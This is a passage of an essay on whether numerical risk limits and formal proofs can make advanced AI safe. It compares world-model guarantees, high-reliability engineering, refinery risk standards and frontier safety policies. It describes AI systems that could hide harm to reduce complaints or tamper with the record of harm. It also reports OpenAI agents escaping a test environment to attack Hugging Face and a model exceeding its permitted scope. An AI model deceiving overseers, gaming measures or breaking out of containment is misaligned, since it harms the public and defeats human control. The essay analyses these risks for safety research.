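Ammann agrees that the guarantee covers only the model, but replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The world model would list all the actions a person might take, without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier would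 have to show that the system is safe in every case.

This is a good answer for a machine with a few measurable quantities. It is less convincing for an agent that deals with the public, because a list broad enough to include everything people might do would rule out most useful actions. Bengio's guardrail also ruled out most useful actions when α was close to zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to build accurate world models. But planning an attack and preventing one require different knowledge. An AI system could have a model good enough to carry out one dangerous plan even if nobody had a model good enough to rule out all of them.

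A footnote in the paper shows how accurate the world model would have to be. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for a million steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an ε of about one in a billion. So the proof still depends on a very small probability, and someone has to show that the *model* is almost never wrong. Model uncertainty is as much of a problem here as it was for the colliders.

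Some supporters of the programme don't expect certainty. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe, replying to the same critic online, points out that the approach doesn't rely on a failure rate of zero, since the specification can contain probabilities. Ammann distinguishes a proof that some probability is below 1% from a weaker proof that an estimate will become accurate if the calculation runs for long enough. With the weaker proof, the estimate at any given moment may still have missed an important possibility, as can happen with importance sampling.

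Ammann also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching it to a more cautious mode if observations differ from the model's predictions. Monitoring could have caught the mistake about Anthropic's test network, because a machine with no internet connection should not receive replies from outside. Monitoring would not help if the harm itself were the first sign of a mistake.

### Can anyone specify the harm?

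A threshold of one in a billion means little until the event it applies to is defined. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could measure something else instead, such as the number of complaints, but a measure that works well in normal conditions can stop working once a capable system optimises for it. For example, the system might learn to reduce complaints by giving advice whose harm nobody notices.

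Bengio and colleagues consider a system that tampers with the record of harm. One theory describes when harm occurs, and another describes when somebody records it. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data will show which is right. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories. It can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering counts as a harm under the theory about actual harm.

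Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, argues that there is a more basic difficulty. Byrnes, who researches AI safety, used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor that had to work inside the Sun's corona. They knew exactly what each part was supposed to do. For example, a sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise below a set level, as long as its surroundings stayed within specified limits. The engineers could then model the part in detail and check the model's predictions against many kinds of test.

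Byrnes contrasts this with an AI system that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have written down what he should do in every situation, because nobody had yet thought of the company's later cloud computing business. Such a system would be valuable because it could work out what to do when nobody else knew.

Byrnes argues that writing the specification as a long list of prohibitions, such as a ban on breaking the law, doesn't help. A system that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes. If it follows their spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would do just as well, and nobody knows how to build a system that reliably follows either that rule or the list.

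Byrnes still sees value in high-reliability engineering. The solar sensor had to work the first time it entered the corona, and the first AI systems able to seize power irreversibly will likewise have to behave well the first time they have the chance. Byrnes therefore thinks that something like the engineers' deep understanding is essential, and that nobody is close to having it.

In the comments below the post, one reader suggests aiming for high reliability on narrower tasks, such as making a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a dry indoor track, where it might be 99.99% reliable and still be useless at high speed in cold rain. Another reader suggests specifying the unwanted outcome and the conditions that make it possible. For example, if lightning must not strike a machine, engineers can design it so that it is never outside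 during a thunderstorm.

The lightning example shows where a numerical limit can work. A bank can define "sends more than $10,000 to a new account without approval" precisely enough to count every case, and could reasonably set a yearly limit on such transfers. Dalrymple and colleagues propose several tasks of this kind, such as building DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Byrnes's argument is much stronger against a numerical limit on "harm" in general when the system will do things no one has thought of. Most of the danger would then come from events the specification leaves out, and C does not apply to those.

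### Limits from other industries

Several writers have asked what would happen if AI developers had to meet the standards of older industries. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the personal view of an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. Oil companies plot each risk on a grid by its yearly probability and its consequences. The engineer estimates that a well-run refinery routinely accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source. That is about an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash.

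For AI, the engineer uses a 2023 survey in which experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Even 5% is nearly 17,000 times the three-in-a-million risk that Compton would have tolerated for the atomic bomb, according to Buck's disputed account. The engineer very roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in research on controlling AI would cut it by another factor of ten. Together, they would reduce a 5% risk to between one in 2,000 and one in 20,000, at least about 17 times Compton's figure.

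The engineer acknowledges that the comparison is rough. The survey covers the risk from the whole field, whereas a refinery's limit applies to one source of risk in one year. Refineries also have decades of accident records, while the 5% is a summary of opinions. But even if the experts' estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still far exceed any limit the engineer's old industry would accept for an accident on that scale.

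The essay also leaves out the benefits of AI, as its author acknowledges, and a limit that ignores benefits can do harm. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong at least 1% of the time. An AI system that did so once in 10,000 doses would exceed a limit of one in a billion by a factor of 100,000. But if a hospital rejected the system for exceeding the limit, its patients would receive at least a hundred times as many wrong doses as they would with the system. In this case, comparing the system with the alternative is clearly better than applying a fixed limit.

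Weighing risks against benefits works well in the hospital because the same patients face the risks and receive the benefits, and staff can measure both error rates. Similarly, NASA accepts a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, far more than a refinery would accept, and the crew know the danger and think the work is worth it. But most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk.

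The benefits and harms of very advanced AI are also much harder to estimate. If a system might cure most diseases or might kill everyone, whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure and on how much future generations count.

According to the engineer, refineries look for a good ratio of benefit to cost when only money is at stake, but reduce serious dangers to people to an acceptable level. An AI developer could do the same by setting a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe and comparing costs and benefits for everything else. The limit would have to be low enough that people who gain nothing from the system could reasonably accept it.

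### What developers use instead of a probability

The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. Since 2023, leading companies have instead adopted frontier safety policies, which set out how they will handle the dangers of their most advanced models. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says they aim to keep risks at "an acceptable level".

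OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, uses capability thresholds. In September 2026 the company announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The threshold describes what the model *can* do, and reaching it requires the company to apply stronger safeguards.

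A capability threshold limits one part of the risk. For an attack that only a highly capable model could carry out,

P(harm) ≤ P(the model is capable of it) × P(the safeguards fail, if it is)

Testers can assess the first factor, the probability that the model can carry out an attack, by asking it to attack practice targets. As long as the model is clearly incapable, the company doesn't need to know the second factor. But once a model reaches the threshold, the first factor is close to one, and the risk depends on how often the safeguards fail.

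OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection that the company uses, including isolated test environments, monitoring, and training the model to behave well. Before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release, the company judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone.

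Using several layers is sensible, but "sufficient" could mean a one in 100 chance of a serious attack or one in a million, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held two models to the same standard, and they can't add its risk to that of other companies. A numerical limit would be useful only if it came with the evidence behind it, because otherwise a company could choose a very low number that nobody could check.

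Older industries present such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run in which an advanced model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

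OpenAI favours capability as the basis for law as well. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on the company's behalf for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety rules in the United States. The company has published a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

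OpenAI has since proposed a numerical limit on capability, rather than on the probability of a dangerous action. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. They argue that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if it became far too capable for people to understand. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its model crossed a limit. The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits.

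The main measure, alongside other tests, would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word piece, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally probable ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement models gain from reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

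Perplexity also can't replace a limit on the probability of harm, because the same model can be much more dangerous in some conditions than in others. In the security exercise that MindStudio reported, clearer instructions alone made Astra far less likely to exceed its permitted scope, but a perplexity limit would give the same result under either set of instructions.
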